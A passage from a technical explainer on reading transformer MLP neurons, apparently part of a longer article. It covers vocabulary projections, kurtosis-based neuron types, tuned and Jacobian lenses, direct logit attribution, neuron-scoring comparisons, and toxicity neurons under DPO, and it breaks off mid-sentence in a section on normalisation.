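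Even in the best layers, the top token didn't match the next word for more than 96% of neurons. But the test is harsh, since it uses one text per neuron and accepts only an exact match. A neuron that promotes words for drinks fails if its top token is "coffee" and the next word is "tea".

Neurons with more sharply peaked projections did better. Geva and colleagues applied softmax to each projection and picked the 100 neurons with the highest top-token probability. Of these, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token followed at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest trigger texts. Among the neurons they list, "part" followed 92% of one neuron's 50 texts, while "jail" followed only 4% of another's. The softmax probability is a rough guide because it also rises when a neuron's output weight vector is longer.

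### Asking annotators for themes

In 2022, Geva and colleagues asked whether people could find themes in the lists. They sampled ten neurons from each layer of the same Wikipedia model and of the 12-layer GPT-2, 280 in all. They gave graduate students in natural language processing the top 30 tokens for each neuron. The students looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens and marked which tokens belonged to each pattern. They took an average of 8.5 minutes per neuron. The table gives the share of top tokens they assigned to a pattern.

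| | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole MLP outputs | 39.4% | 46% |
| Whole MLP outputs, not counting stopwords and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

Real neurons score clearly higher than random vectors, but random vectors still score far above zero because patterns can appear in their token lists by chance. If a tenth of a vocabulary were names, a list of 30 random tokens would contain four or more names about 35% of the time. The Wikipedia model's vocabulary contains many names, and names were the only patterns the students found in its random lists. The gap between real neurons and random vectors is wider for patterns of meaning. In GPT-2, the students assigned 24.9% of the real neurons' tokens to such patterns, compared with only 4% of the random vectors' tokens.

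The last two rows show how much the score can depend on what counts as a pattern. GPT-2's whole MLP outputs scored higher than its single neurons, but mostly because their lists were full of punctuation marks and words like "the". When these were excluded, the MLP outputs scored below the random vectors. The same exclusions lowered the single neurons' score only from 37% to 36.7%. An annotator therefore has to decide what to exclude before looking at any list.

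The published protocol doesn't mention blinding. Annotators who know that a list comes from a real neuron may look harder for a theme. In a blind version, the experimenter mixes real and random lists and hides the layer numbers. Two annotators read each list, to see how much the themes depend on the annotator.

The students found themes at every depth, covering 20% to 65% of the top tokens in GPT-2's layers and 40% to 70% in the Wikipedia model's. The trigger-text test produced almost no matches below layer 11. This difference fits Geva and colleagues' view that neurons promote concepts more than particular next words, but the themes in the lower layers may also be signals for later layers. Annotation can't distinguish between these explanations, because the annotators never see what the model predicts.

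### The shape of the whole projection

A list of 30 tokens leaves out more than 99.9% of GPT-2's vocabulary. Summary statistics use all the scores. For a projection with score $r_t$ for token $t$, mean $\mu$ and $V$ tokens, the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t (r_t - \mu)^2$$

and the skewness and kurtosis are

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{r_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{3}, \qquad \text{Kurt} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{r_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{4} - 3$$

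Subtracting 3 from the kurtosis makes it zero for a normal distribution (the bell curve). A random vector's score for each token is a sum of hundreds of small random terms, so the distribution of its scores across tokens tends to be roughly bell-shaped.

Variance measures how strongly the neuron separates tokens overall. Skewness is positive if the extreme scores are mostly high and negative if they are mostly low. Kurtosis depends on the fourth power of each score's distance from the mean, so a few extreme tokens can dominate it. The table shows all three for made-up projections over 50,000 tokens. Each projection starts from bell-shaped background scores with a variance of 1, and some tokens' scores then move up or down.

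| Change to the background scores | Variance | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 tokens up by 6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 50 tokens up by 10 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| 50 tokens down by 10 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 8.2 |
| 1 token up by 25 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| Half the tokens up by 3, half down by 3 | 10.0 | 0 | −1.6 |

High kurtosis means that the neuron affects a small set of tokens much more than the rest. It doesn't show that those tokens belong together, because one extreme token gives nearly the same kurtosis as fifty related ones. Glitch tokens can cause high kurtosis because their unembedding rows may have extreme lengths. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) search for high-kurtosis directions to split neurons with mixed meanings, and exclude known glitch tokens because the search would otherwise settle on them.

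A neuron with low kurtosis can still have a clear role. The neuron in the table's last row divides the whole vocabulary in two, but its kurtosis is below that of a random vector and only its variance stands out. Low variance doesn't prove that a neuron is unimportant either. In one GPT-2 medium model, the neuron with the lowest variance has large output weights and changes the model's confidence through the normalisation scale.

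Variance grows with the square of the output weights' length, while skewness and kurtosis don't depend on that length. Dividing each neuron's output weights by their length makes variances comparable between neurons. In gated models, the sign of the skewness needs careful interpretation because the stored sign of the output weights is arbitrary. Variance and kurtosis don't depend on that sign.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

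Gurnee and colleagues used these statistics to sort neurons in five GPT-2 medium models that differ only in their random starting weights. They named three types:

- A prediction neuron has high kurtosis and positive skewness. One example raises the logits of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which usually stand for years.
- A suppression neuron has high kurtosis and negative skewness. One example lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
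- A partition neuron has high variance. One example raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the others.

They also replaced human annotators with several hundred automatic labels, such as "contains a digit" or "all capitals". For a label that applies to a fraction $\beta$ of the tokens, they computed

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2_{\text{without}} + \beta\,\sigma^2_{\text{with}}}{\sigma^2}$$

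where $\sigma^2_{\text{with}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{without}}$ are the variances of the scores among tokens with and without the label. The result is the share of the total variance that the label explains. Unlike a top-30 list, it takes account of tokens that fit the theme but have ordinary scores. It can only find themes for which somebody has written a label, though, and trying hundreds of labels on one neuron makes a chance fit more likely, so random vectors should go through the same search.

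In all five GPT-2 models, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle layer onwards, then the balance shifted suddenly towards suppression neurons at the very end of the network. GPT-2's tied embeddings might have caused this pattern, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same pattern. The agreement between separately trained models is good evidence that the types aren't accidents of one training run.

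The finding also corrects the earlier claim that MLP layers build predictions by promoting concepts, because late layers suppress concepts too. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For instance, a neuron that lowers the logits of years is most active just before a year. They suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together give a better-calibrated estimate. Someone who saw only the trigger texts would probably conclude that the neuron predicts years. The neuron would count as a failure in the 2020 trigger-text test, because the token that follows is near the bottom of the neuron's list. Some of the mismatches in that test may therefore come from neurons whose projections were right.

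### Kurtosis and known concept neurons

In April 2026, Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether kurtosis picks out neurons already linked to a single concept. Hong and colleagues had identified such neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, and had shown that ablating them makes the model worse at producing knowledge about the concept. Avrahamy and colleagues compared the kurtosis of these neurons' projections with that of random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron's kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B.

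The comparison is partly circular, because the concept neurons were already known for having coherent vocabulary projections. The ablation results don't depend on those projections, so the test still links a weight statistic to the model's behavior. The test is less informative about how to find new concept neurons. In a layer with 10,000 neurons, 50 of them known concept neurons, a cutoff at the 90th percentile would select about 1,000 neurons but only 25 of the 50. Kurtosis is useful for deciding which neurons to examine first, but it isn't enough to determine whether a particular neuron represents one concept.

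Avrahamy and colleagues also tracked kurtosis while OLMo-2-7B was trained on 4 trillion tokens. The median was near zero before training, rose sharply early on and then levelled off. Kurtosis was highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers, and other model families showed a similar concentration in middle-to-late layers. The untrained model has the same architecture and vocabulary, so its kurtosis is another random baseline, and the rise from it shows that training produces the peaked projections.

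### Why early layers read badly

An early neuron's projection can still be right about the neuron's direct contribution even if it scores low, but that contribution may be a small part of the neuron's total effect.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium that acts on an attention head in the next layer. When the neuron is more active, the head attends more to the special token at the beginning of the text, and the head's output shrinks. The list of tokens from the neuron's weight projection does not show this effect.

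The size of the omission can be written down for small changes. If one adds a small vector $\delta$ to the stream after layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers, the final stream at the same position changes by approximately $J\delta$. Leaving aside effects that pass through other positions, the matrix $J$ is a product with one factor per later layer:

$$J = (I + F'_L)\cdots(I + F'_{\ell+2})(I + F'_{\ell+1})$$

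Here $F'_k$ contains the derivatives of layer $k$'s output with respect to its input, and $J$ is a Jacobian. The weight projection replaces the whole product with the identity matrix $I$. This is exact for the last MLP layer, because no layer follows it. The projection leaves out more terms for neurons in earlier layers.

For example, neuron B of the toy model projects to zero for every token. Suppose it sits in an early layer, and a later layer adds half of coordinate 4 to coordinate 1. The neuron's output weights of (0, 0, 0, 4) then arrive as (2, 0, 0, 4), which gives "Paris" a raw score of 2 instead of 0.

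In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues tested how far the layers share one set of directions. They computed the covariance of the stream's coordinates at each layer and found that it differed more between layers that were farther apart, often with a sharp change at the final layer. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with very large variance appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison, but the gradual drift remained when those coordinates were removed.

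"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also compares the logit lens's average prediction with the model's average final prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens consistently gave some tokens more probability than the final predictions did. The average final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models tested differed by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the current input token in more than half of the layers. The top tokens from projecting an early neuron's weights may likewise reflect the input more than the next token.

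### Translating early layers with the tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a learned translation before the unembedding. For each layer $\ell$, Belrose and colleagues train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, and apply the ordinary logit lens to

$$A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after that layer. Training starts from the identity matrix and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the resulting prediction is as close as possible to the model's own final prediction. The model's weights stay fixed. A full set of translators took under an hour on eight graphics processors.

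A neuron's output weights go through the same matrix. In the notation of the full weight projection, the translated version is

$$C\,U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P\,A_\ell\, w_i$$

with $P$ left out for RMSNorm models. The vector $b_\ell$ has to be left out as well. It stands for what later layers add on average, and including it would push the same tokens up every neuron's list.

On whole streams, the tuned lens predicted the final output much better than the logit lens and had far less bias. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens depends on the same information as the model. They found the directions in the stream that mattered most to the lens in Pythia 410M, replaced each direction's value with its average, and measured the change in the model's output. At layer 18, the rank correlation between a direction's importance to the lens and its importance to the model was 0.89.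 The improvement was smaller for fixed weights, where the translated lists were better than the plain ones for some models and never worse.

The method's weakness is that its training goal rewards any correlation with the final prediction. For example, if one neuron is active on French text and another part of the model produces French words from other information, the neuron's activity and the French words will occur together. The translator may then map the neuron's direction to French words even if later layers don't use it. The 0.89 correlation makes this less worrying for the most important directions, but those directions are not single neurons.

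### Average Jacobians

A newer method computes the translation from the model's derivatives. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens. For each layer it uses the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

an average over 1,000 prompts, over positions $t$, and over the same or later positions $t'$. Setting $J_\ell = I$ gives back the logit lens. To read a neuron, one puts $J_\ell$ in the place of $A_\ell$ in the formula above. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies essentially this step to other fixed directions, scoring each token by an inner product and reporting both ends of the ranking.

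The average is meant to separate a general tendency from the effects of one particular text. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) instead computes a Jacobian for each input, which describes that input's prediction almost exactly. Because the matrix changes with the input, this method can't give a neuron one fixed list of tokens.

Averaging can also hide how an effect varies between contexts. If the later layer in the toy example copied coordinate 4 to coordinate 1 in only a tenth of contexts, the average score for "Paris" would be 0.2, although the true value is 2 in those contexts and 0 in all others. Effects of opposite sign in different contexts can cancel out. The average also includes later positions, so the score is no longer a change in the next token's logit, and a high score may mean that the neuron makes a token more likely several words later.

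In Anthropic's tests, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gave interpretable tokens at depths where the logit lens did not, and the two agreed closely in the last several layers. The researchers still considered the logit lens quite useful in practice. When the model had to work out an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of that step, and the researchers found it less useful than the other two for studying such steps.

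Roughly the first third of the model gave noisy results, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the best range at about 38% to 92% of the depth. A variant called the R-Lens computes the derivatives differently to try to read earlier layers more cleanly. *U-Space* (2026) tested it on a task about model uncertainty and found no improvement in the early layers.

In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* (2026), a self-described beginner reported that the Jacobian lens recovered the model's next token less well than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead. The main fits used only 30 to 150 sequences, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so this is weak evidence about larger models, but it is a reason to try the plain projection first on GPT-2.

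The same post describes a false success that could easily occur with neurons too. After the author set all but the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ to zero, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all of them commas, spaces and similar filler, which score well because they are common. A translation matrix can pull many unrelated vectors towards the same few tokens. The random vectors used as a baseline therefore need to go through the same matrix as the neurons, because a baseline from the plain projection would miss any theme that the matrix introduces.

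## Measuring a neuron's direct contribution on real text

Measuring a neuron's direct contribution requires running the model to get the neuron's activation and the final normalisation scale, the two factors that a weight projection leaves out. Multiplying the projection by both gives the amount the neuron adds directly to each token's logit at one position in one text.

### The procedure

1. Choose the predicting position. A model predicts each token from the residual stream one position earlier, so for "Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris" this is the position of "is".
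2. Run the model on the text and record the neuron's activation at that position. In a gated model, this is the product of the two readings, not the gate's output alone.
3. Record the final normalisation scale at the same position.
4. Multiply the weight projection by the activation and divide by the scale.

In the toy model, the final residual stream is (8, 4, 1, 12), so the scale is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{8^2 + 4^2 + 1^2 + 12^2}{4}} = 7.5$$

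Neuron A has an activation of 2 and raw scores of 2 for "Paris" and 1 for "London". With a scale of 7.5, it adds 2 × 2 / 7.5 = 0.533 to the logit of "Paris" and 2 × 1 / 7.5 = 0.267 to the logit of "London". Suppose the scale is also 7.5 on two other texts, but A's activation is 0 on the first and −2 on the second. A contributes nothing on the first text, and on the second it lowers the logit of "Paris" by 0.533 and that of "London" by 0.267. The weight projection ranks "Paris" first in all three cases.

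The final logit of "Paris" on the original text is 8 / 7.5 = 1.067, so neuron A contributed half of it. The contributions of all neurons, attention layers, biases and the embedding should add up to the model's logits, apart from the constant that centring removes, so comparing the two is a good way to test a script. If they disagree, likely causes are a missing gain, a mix-up between raw and processed weights, or a scale taken from the wrong position.

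The procedure also takes little compute. Llama-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or 352,256 in all. For one target token, each neuron's score is a single dot product that only has to be computed once, and one run of the model gives every activation on the text. Switching the neurons off one at a time would take 352,256 runs for the same text.

*ACE* (2025), a paper on editing facts in language models, proves that each neuron's contribution to a logit is strictly additive and independent of the other neurons, but the proof leaves out the final normalisation. When the shared normalisation scale is included, the contributions at one position still add up but are no longer independent. The procedure also leaves out the neuron's own effect on the scale, which is the main way the confidence neurons in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) affect the logits.

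A neuron's direct contribution excludes whatever later layers compute from its output. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, counts that as an indirect effect. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) calls this kind of reading illusory for a component that works mainly through later components, because the reading then describes a side effect.

The procedure also misses neurons at earlier positions, whose output can reach the predicting position only through attention. *ADAG* (2026) applied a measure that includes those routes to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 web documents. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the correct next token was at an earlier position.

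### Choosing the target

The simplest target is the logit of one token. *Sharing Matters* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024) uses it to study how neurons in multilingual models help produce a correct answer. Its effective score multiplies the neuron's output weights by its activation, then takes the dot product of the result with the answer's embedding. The score leaves out the normalisation scale, and it can be high for a neuron that raises every logit equally unless one centres the unembedding first.

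A difference between two logits needs no centring, but a neuron's contribution to it depends on which tokens are compared. Neuron A contributes 0.267 to the difference between "Paris" and "London", and 0.533 to the difference between "Paris" and "the". The second token should therefore fit the question. "London" is sensible for studying how the model picks the right capital, and "the" for studying why it names a city at all.

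A logit difference doesn't show whether the neuron raised one token's logit or lowered the other's, and it doesn't show how the neuron affected any other token. For example, a neuron could add 1 to the difference between "Paris" and "London" while adding 5 to the logit for "Rome".

When the question is about a concept, the target can be a set of tokens. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, looked for neurons in GPT-2 large that represent hate speech. They removed one neuron at a time, took the change in log-probability of each word on a list of hateful words, and added up the absolute values:

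$$E_i = \sum_{t \in T} \left| \log p_t^{\text{without } i} - \log p_t \right|$$

Because of the absolute values, a neuron that suppresses hateful words scores as high as one that promotes them. A neuron that strongly promotes "the" can also score high, because it lowers the probability of every word on the list. The gender-bias version reduces the second problem by subtracting the same sum for a contrasting list of words.

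Kavuri and colleagues also don't measure the neurons on real text. They average the final-layer stream over 2,000 hateful comments and feed the result to the model as if it were an embedding. This saves a lot of computation, but the activations may be unlike those on any actual comment.

### Probability and log-probability

One may want to know how much more likely a neuron made a token, which logits don't show directly. With $p_v$ again standing for the tokens' probabilities without the neuron and $c_v$ for what it adds to their logits, the log-probability of token $t$ changes by

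$$\Delta \log p_t = c_t - \log \sum_v p_v\, e^{c_v}$$

The first term is the neuron's direct contribution. The second term contains the probabilities $p_v$, which depend on everything else in the residual stream. Therefore, two neurons that add the same vector can get different scores if the rest of the stream differs.

*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) illustrates this with a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A neuron adds 3 to the first token's logit and 1 to each of the others. The table compares this case with one where the logits start at 4, 3, 2 and 1.

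| Starting logits | Probability of first token | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in logit difference from any other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.03 → 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.81 | 2 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.64 → 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 2 |

The neuron changes the token's log-probability more in the first case and its probability more in the second. The logit differences change by the same amount in both.

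Yu and Ananiadou propose scoring a neuron's importance by the increase in log-probability from adding its contribution to the stream just before its MLP layer's output. Their formulas omit the final normalisation. Adding the contribution to an intermediate stream and removing it from the final one generally change the log-probability by different amounts, whereas the logit contribution is the same in both cases if the normalisation scale is fixed.

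The choice between probability and log-probability also affects which layers look important. In Llama-7B, the neurons with the largest probability increases were in layers 23 to 31, while those with the highest log-probability scores came from layer 17 onwards. To explain this, Yu and Ananiadou moved in 60 equal steps from the first layer's input to the final stream and computed the correct token's probability at each step. Log-probability rose roughly in a straight line over the first 40 steps, but most of the rise in probability came in the last 20. An early contribution towards the correct token therefore barely changes its probability, even if the final prediction depends on that contribution.

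Log-probability scores add up approximately. For six types of factual question, the scores of all MLP neurons in Llama-7B sum to between 2.5 and 6.5, while the scores of whole MLP layers sum to between 1.7 and 5.6. The two sums differ by 8% to 44%. Positive and negative neuron scores also largely cancel. The positive scores alone sum to about 70 to 90, so a long list of helpful neurons is little indication of how much the MLP layers helped overall.

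### Comparing eight ways of scoring neurons

Yu and Ananiadou also tested whether different scores pick out neurons the model's predictions depend on. They used questions with one-token answers, such as a country or a colour, and kept only those where the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. This left 1,350 sentences for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each sentence, they switched off the ten MLP neurons with the highest scores and ran the model again. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer afterwards.

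| Score used to choose the ten neurons | GPT-2 large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons switched off | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log-probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log-probability from the neuron's contribution alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Size of activation ÷ answer's rank in the weight projection | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 1 ÷ answer's rank in the weight projection | 5.8% | 18.1% |
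| Length of output weights | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Size of activation × length of output weights | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Size of activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Selecting neurons by the weight projection alone finds some useful ones, but many of those selected are probably inactive on the sentence in question. Selecting by activation alone is worse. Switching off the most active neurons made the right answer slightly more likely, possibly because those neurons were promoting other answers. Dividing the activation by the answer's rank in the projection works much better than either measure alone.

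The plain direct contribution isn't in the table, but the third row is a close substitute. When a neuron's contributions are small, the log-probability they produce by themselves is nearly the centred direct contribution minus a constant, so the two scores rank neurons almost identically. The third row's results are only slightly worse than those for the log-probability increase, and Yu and Ananiadou give no error margins. A small loss of accuracy seems acceptable for a score that adds up exactly and doesn't depend on where in the stream one starts.

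The results also bear on a second measure that Wang and colleagues use, the contribution score. To compute it, they multiply the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector, then divide by the sum of these products across the layer. They intend the score to measure influence on the output in general, and it shouldn't be taken as evidence that a neuron supports a particular answer.

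### Zero or average activation

The procedure compares the neuron with an activation of zero. To use another reference value $a_{\text{ref}}$, one replaces the activation by a difference:

$$\frac{(a_i - a_{\text{ref}}) \times \text{score}_t}{s}$$

If neuron A's activation averages 1.5 over ordinary text, its contribution to "Paris" relative to that average is (2 − 1.5) × 2 / 7.5 = 0.133. If the average is 3, the relative contribution is −0.267. In that case, A still promotes "Paris" here, adding 0.533 compared with an activation of zero, but less than it does on average.

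A baseline of zero is the right choice for dividing a logit among its sources, because the shares then sum to the whole logit. The neuron's average activation is a better baseline for explaining why the model treats this text differently from others, because subtracting it removes whatever the neuron adds everywhere. The result then depends on which texts are averaged.

An "inactive" GPT-2 neuron usually has a slightly negative activation rather than zero, so it still subtracts a little of its output weights from the residual stream. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found that 87% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium had negative average activations on prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The combined effect of tens of thousands of such neurons may be significant, even though each one's effect is negligible.

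A third possibility is the neuron's activation on a matched text, such as a prompt that differs in one word. Comparing the two texts isolates the part of the contribution that depends on that word.

### Summarising many texts

A measurement describes only the position where it was taken, and Wang and colleagues show that it generalises poorly. They translated each test question into ten languages and sorted the neurons of BLOOMZ-7B by whether they were active in all, some, one or none of the languages. On a factual knowledge task, almost no neuron stayed in the same category for every question. Of the neurons that were inactive in all ten languages on a given question, fewer than 10% were inactive in all ten throughout the test set.

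The usual solution is to measure many positions and report a summary, but different summaries rank neurons differently. For example, one made-up neuron contributes 0.1 to the target at each of 1,000 positions. A second contributes 10 at ten of those positions and nothing at the rest. A third contributes 1 at half of the 1,000 positions and −1 at the other half.

| | Average | Average size | Largest size | Variance |
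|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant neuron | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rare neuron | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Two-sided neuron | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A neuron that contributes a little on every text can have the same average contribution as one that contributes a lot on a few texts, and a neuron whose positive and negative contributions cancel has an average near zero. The maximum reveals the neuron that contributes a lot on a few texts, but it may come from a single unusual text. The variance excludes any contribution that is the same everywhere, which is useful for explaining why predictions differ but not for accounting for everything that makes up a logit.

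*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) uses the average size of a component's contribution to a difference between logits. It studies 50 small transformers that predict the rank of an elliptic curve, a whole number that describes the curve's rational points. By this measure, the second MLP layer's contribution was 3.2 times as large as the first's and 7.5 times as large as a single attention head's, which justified looking at that layer's neurons first. A large average would not by itself show that the layer distinguishes between ranks, because a component that added the same large amount for every curve would also score high.

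### A neuron whose sign depends on the context

Avrahamy and colleagues give an example of a two-sided neuron, number 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a gated model. Its activation is +2.76 on a line of C code full of comparisons and minus signs, and −4.53 on a sentence saying that something "wasn't until 1817".

To describe the neuron's output, they split its output weights into several directions with sharply peaked projections, which they call vocabulary channels. The meaningful tokens are at the top of the list in some channels and at the bottom in others. A positive activation promotes the top tokens, which include "negative", "positive", dashes and closing brackets. A negative activation reverses every list and promotes the bottom tokens, such as "wasn't", "didn't", "until" and "waiting".

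This neuron's strongest activations are negative. They occur in sentences about delay and push towards a different set of words from its top tokens, which are polarity words and code. Reading only the top tokens would miss this, and so would looking only at the texts with the highest activations. *ADAG* avoids the problem by collecting the 20 most extreme examples for each sign. Wang and colleagues use a simpler rule that counts any activation of zero or less as inactive. This does little harm in a plain GELU model, but applied to the full activation of a gated neuron like 9005, it would count the strongest responses as inactive.

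The gate and input readings printed beside the example's two texts multiply to about 3.8 and −9.9, which match the stated activations in sign but not in size. The token lists come from the channels, but the plain projection determines the logits. For the gate weights of 20 other neurons in the same model, the top channel tokens had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in the plain projection. If output weights behave similarly, the logits of some listed words may rise very little. To check "until", one would multiply its score in the plain projection by −4.53 and divide by the scales.

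### The "an" neuron

Miller and Neo (2023), in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, studied the model's behaviour before its weights. They asked how GPT-2 large chooses between " a" and " an" before it has generated the next word. For a prompt about climbing an apple tree and picking something, the model gave " an" a probability of 64%. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", " a" became more likely than " an".

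They then ran the lemon prompt again, but set one neuron at a time in layer 31 to its activation from the apple prompt. Changing neuron 892 alone moved the logit difference between " an" and " a" 50% of the way from its value on the lemon prompt to its value on the apple prompt. Changing the whole MLP layer in the same way moved it 49%. The other neurons in the layer therefore had almost no net effect on this choice, although some may have cancelled each other out. These percentages include the effects of the resulting changes in the four layers that follow.

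The logit difference did not show whether the neuron raised " an" or lowered " a". The output weights suggested that it raised " an", because their dot product with " an" was far higher than with nearly all other tokens. Beyond the one prompt, across about 10 million tokens of varied text, " an" was the top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rose, and always at the highest activations.

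The weights were less reliable when Miller and Neo worked in the other direction. They searched for a token whose dot product with one neuron was much higher than with any other, and found " though" with neuron 1921 in layer 28. This neuron's activation tracked predictions of " though" much less closely than the " an" neuron's activation tracked predictions of " an", because neuron 1921 also promotes " however".

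A stricter search required the neuron and the token to be each other's best match. The top five pairs all showed strong correlations. They are the most extreme pairs in a model with 184,320 MLP neurons, so they don't show how often the weights predict an ordinary neuron's behaviour. Miller and Neo list several reasons the weights may not predict behaviour: many weaker neurons or attention heads may produce the token instead, the neuron may also raise competing tokens, or a later layer may cancel its output.

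### Toxicity neurons before and after preference training

A neuron's weights and its use can also diverge over time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations to favour the preferred one without moving too far from the original model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic and compared the neurons before and after.

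They first trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the final-layer stream, then picked the 128 neurons whose output weights best matched the classifier's direction. Projecting the top neurons' output weights onto the vocabulary gave lists of swear words, insults and sexual terms. After DPO, the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Every set of weights, including the toxic neurons' output weights, still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, so projecting the output weights again would give practically the same lists. But the toxic neurons' average activation while the model generated text had fallen.

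The activations fell because small changes in earlier layers had shifted the stream away from the toxic neurons' input weights. Lee and colleagues found that the output weights of most earlier neurons had changed in the direction opposite to this shift. GELU neurons have a slightly negative resting activation, which flips the sign of the change, so someone who read only the change in the weights would have got the direction of its effect wrong.

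They also multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, and the toxicity score went back up to 0.458. This shows that the neurons could still produce toxic text if the model activated them, but not that their lower activations caused the original improvement.

Yang and colleagues, including Lee, tested that second claim in four models. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average activations after DPO, then measured how much of DPO's improvement this reproduced. It reproduced 23.9% in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. When they changed only the neurons whose top ten tokens included a toxic one, the share ranged from 19.7% in GPT-2 medium to 0.4% in Gemma-2-2B. Reading the weight projections would have identified toxicity as the theme but missed most of the neurons involved.

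To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured every neuron's contribution to the toxicity direction instead of to a token:

$$\Delta_i = \left(a_i^{\text{before}}\, w_i^{\text{before}} - a_i^{\text{after}}\, w_i^{\text{after}}\right) \cdot \frac{q}{\lVert q \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the classifier's direction, and the activations are averages over 20 generated tokens per prompt. The formula leaves out the normalisation scale. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed less towards toxicity and the others pushed more, so the improvement was the small difference between two large opposing changes. Setting all the neurons in the first group to their post-DPO activations reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The result can exceed 100% because this leaves out the neurons that pushed more towards toxicity.

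Yang and colleagues divide the first group into four, by whether a neuron's output weights point towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative. In GPT-2 medium these are four distinct kinds of neuron. The three gated models have only two kinds, because reversing a neuron's input and output weights together changes its group but not its behaviour. A neuron that points towards toxicity and has a positive activation does the same thing as one that points away and has a negative activation. Both were adding toxicity and now add less.

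The group sizes fit this reading. In Llama-3.1-8B, those two groups make up 25.4% and 25.5% of the neurons that improved. The two groups that already reduced toxicity and now reduce it more make up 24.4% and 24.6%. The groups in each pair are just as close in size in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Searching for toxic neurons only by whether their output weights point towards toxicity would therefore miss about half of the neurons that add toxicity in these models, and would include many that reduce it.

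## Accounting for the normalisation layers

Measuring a neuron's direct contribution involves dividing its output by the scale that the model computed from the whole residual stream, including that output. Removing the output would usually change the scale, but the frozen-scale convention ignores this change. This seems to cause little error for most neurons, at least on average, but a few neurons affect the prediction mainly through the scale, and their frozen-scale contributions are close to zero.

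### Frozen and recomputed scales

Take the final stream $x$ at one position, with scale $s$, and a neuron's contribution $c = a_i w_i$. Let $g_t$ be token $t$'s unembedding row with the gain folded in, and let $s'$ be the scale of $x - c$, the stream without the neuron. In a model with RMSNorm, the neuron's effect on the token's logit is

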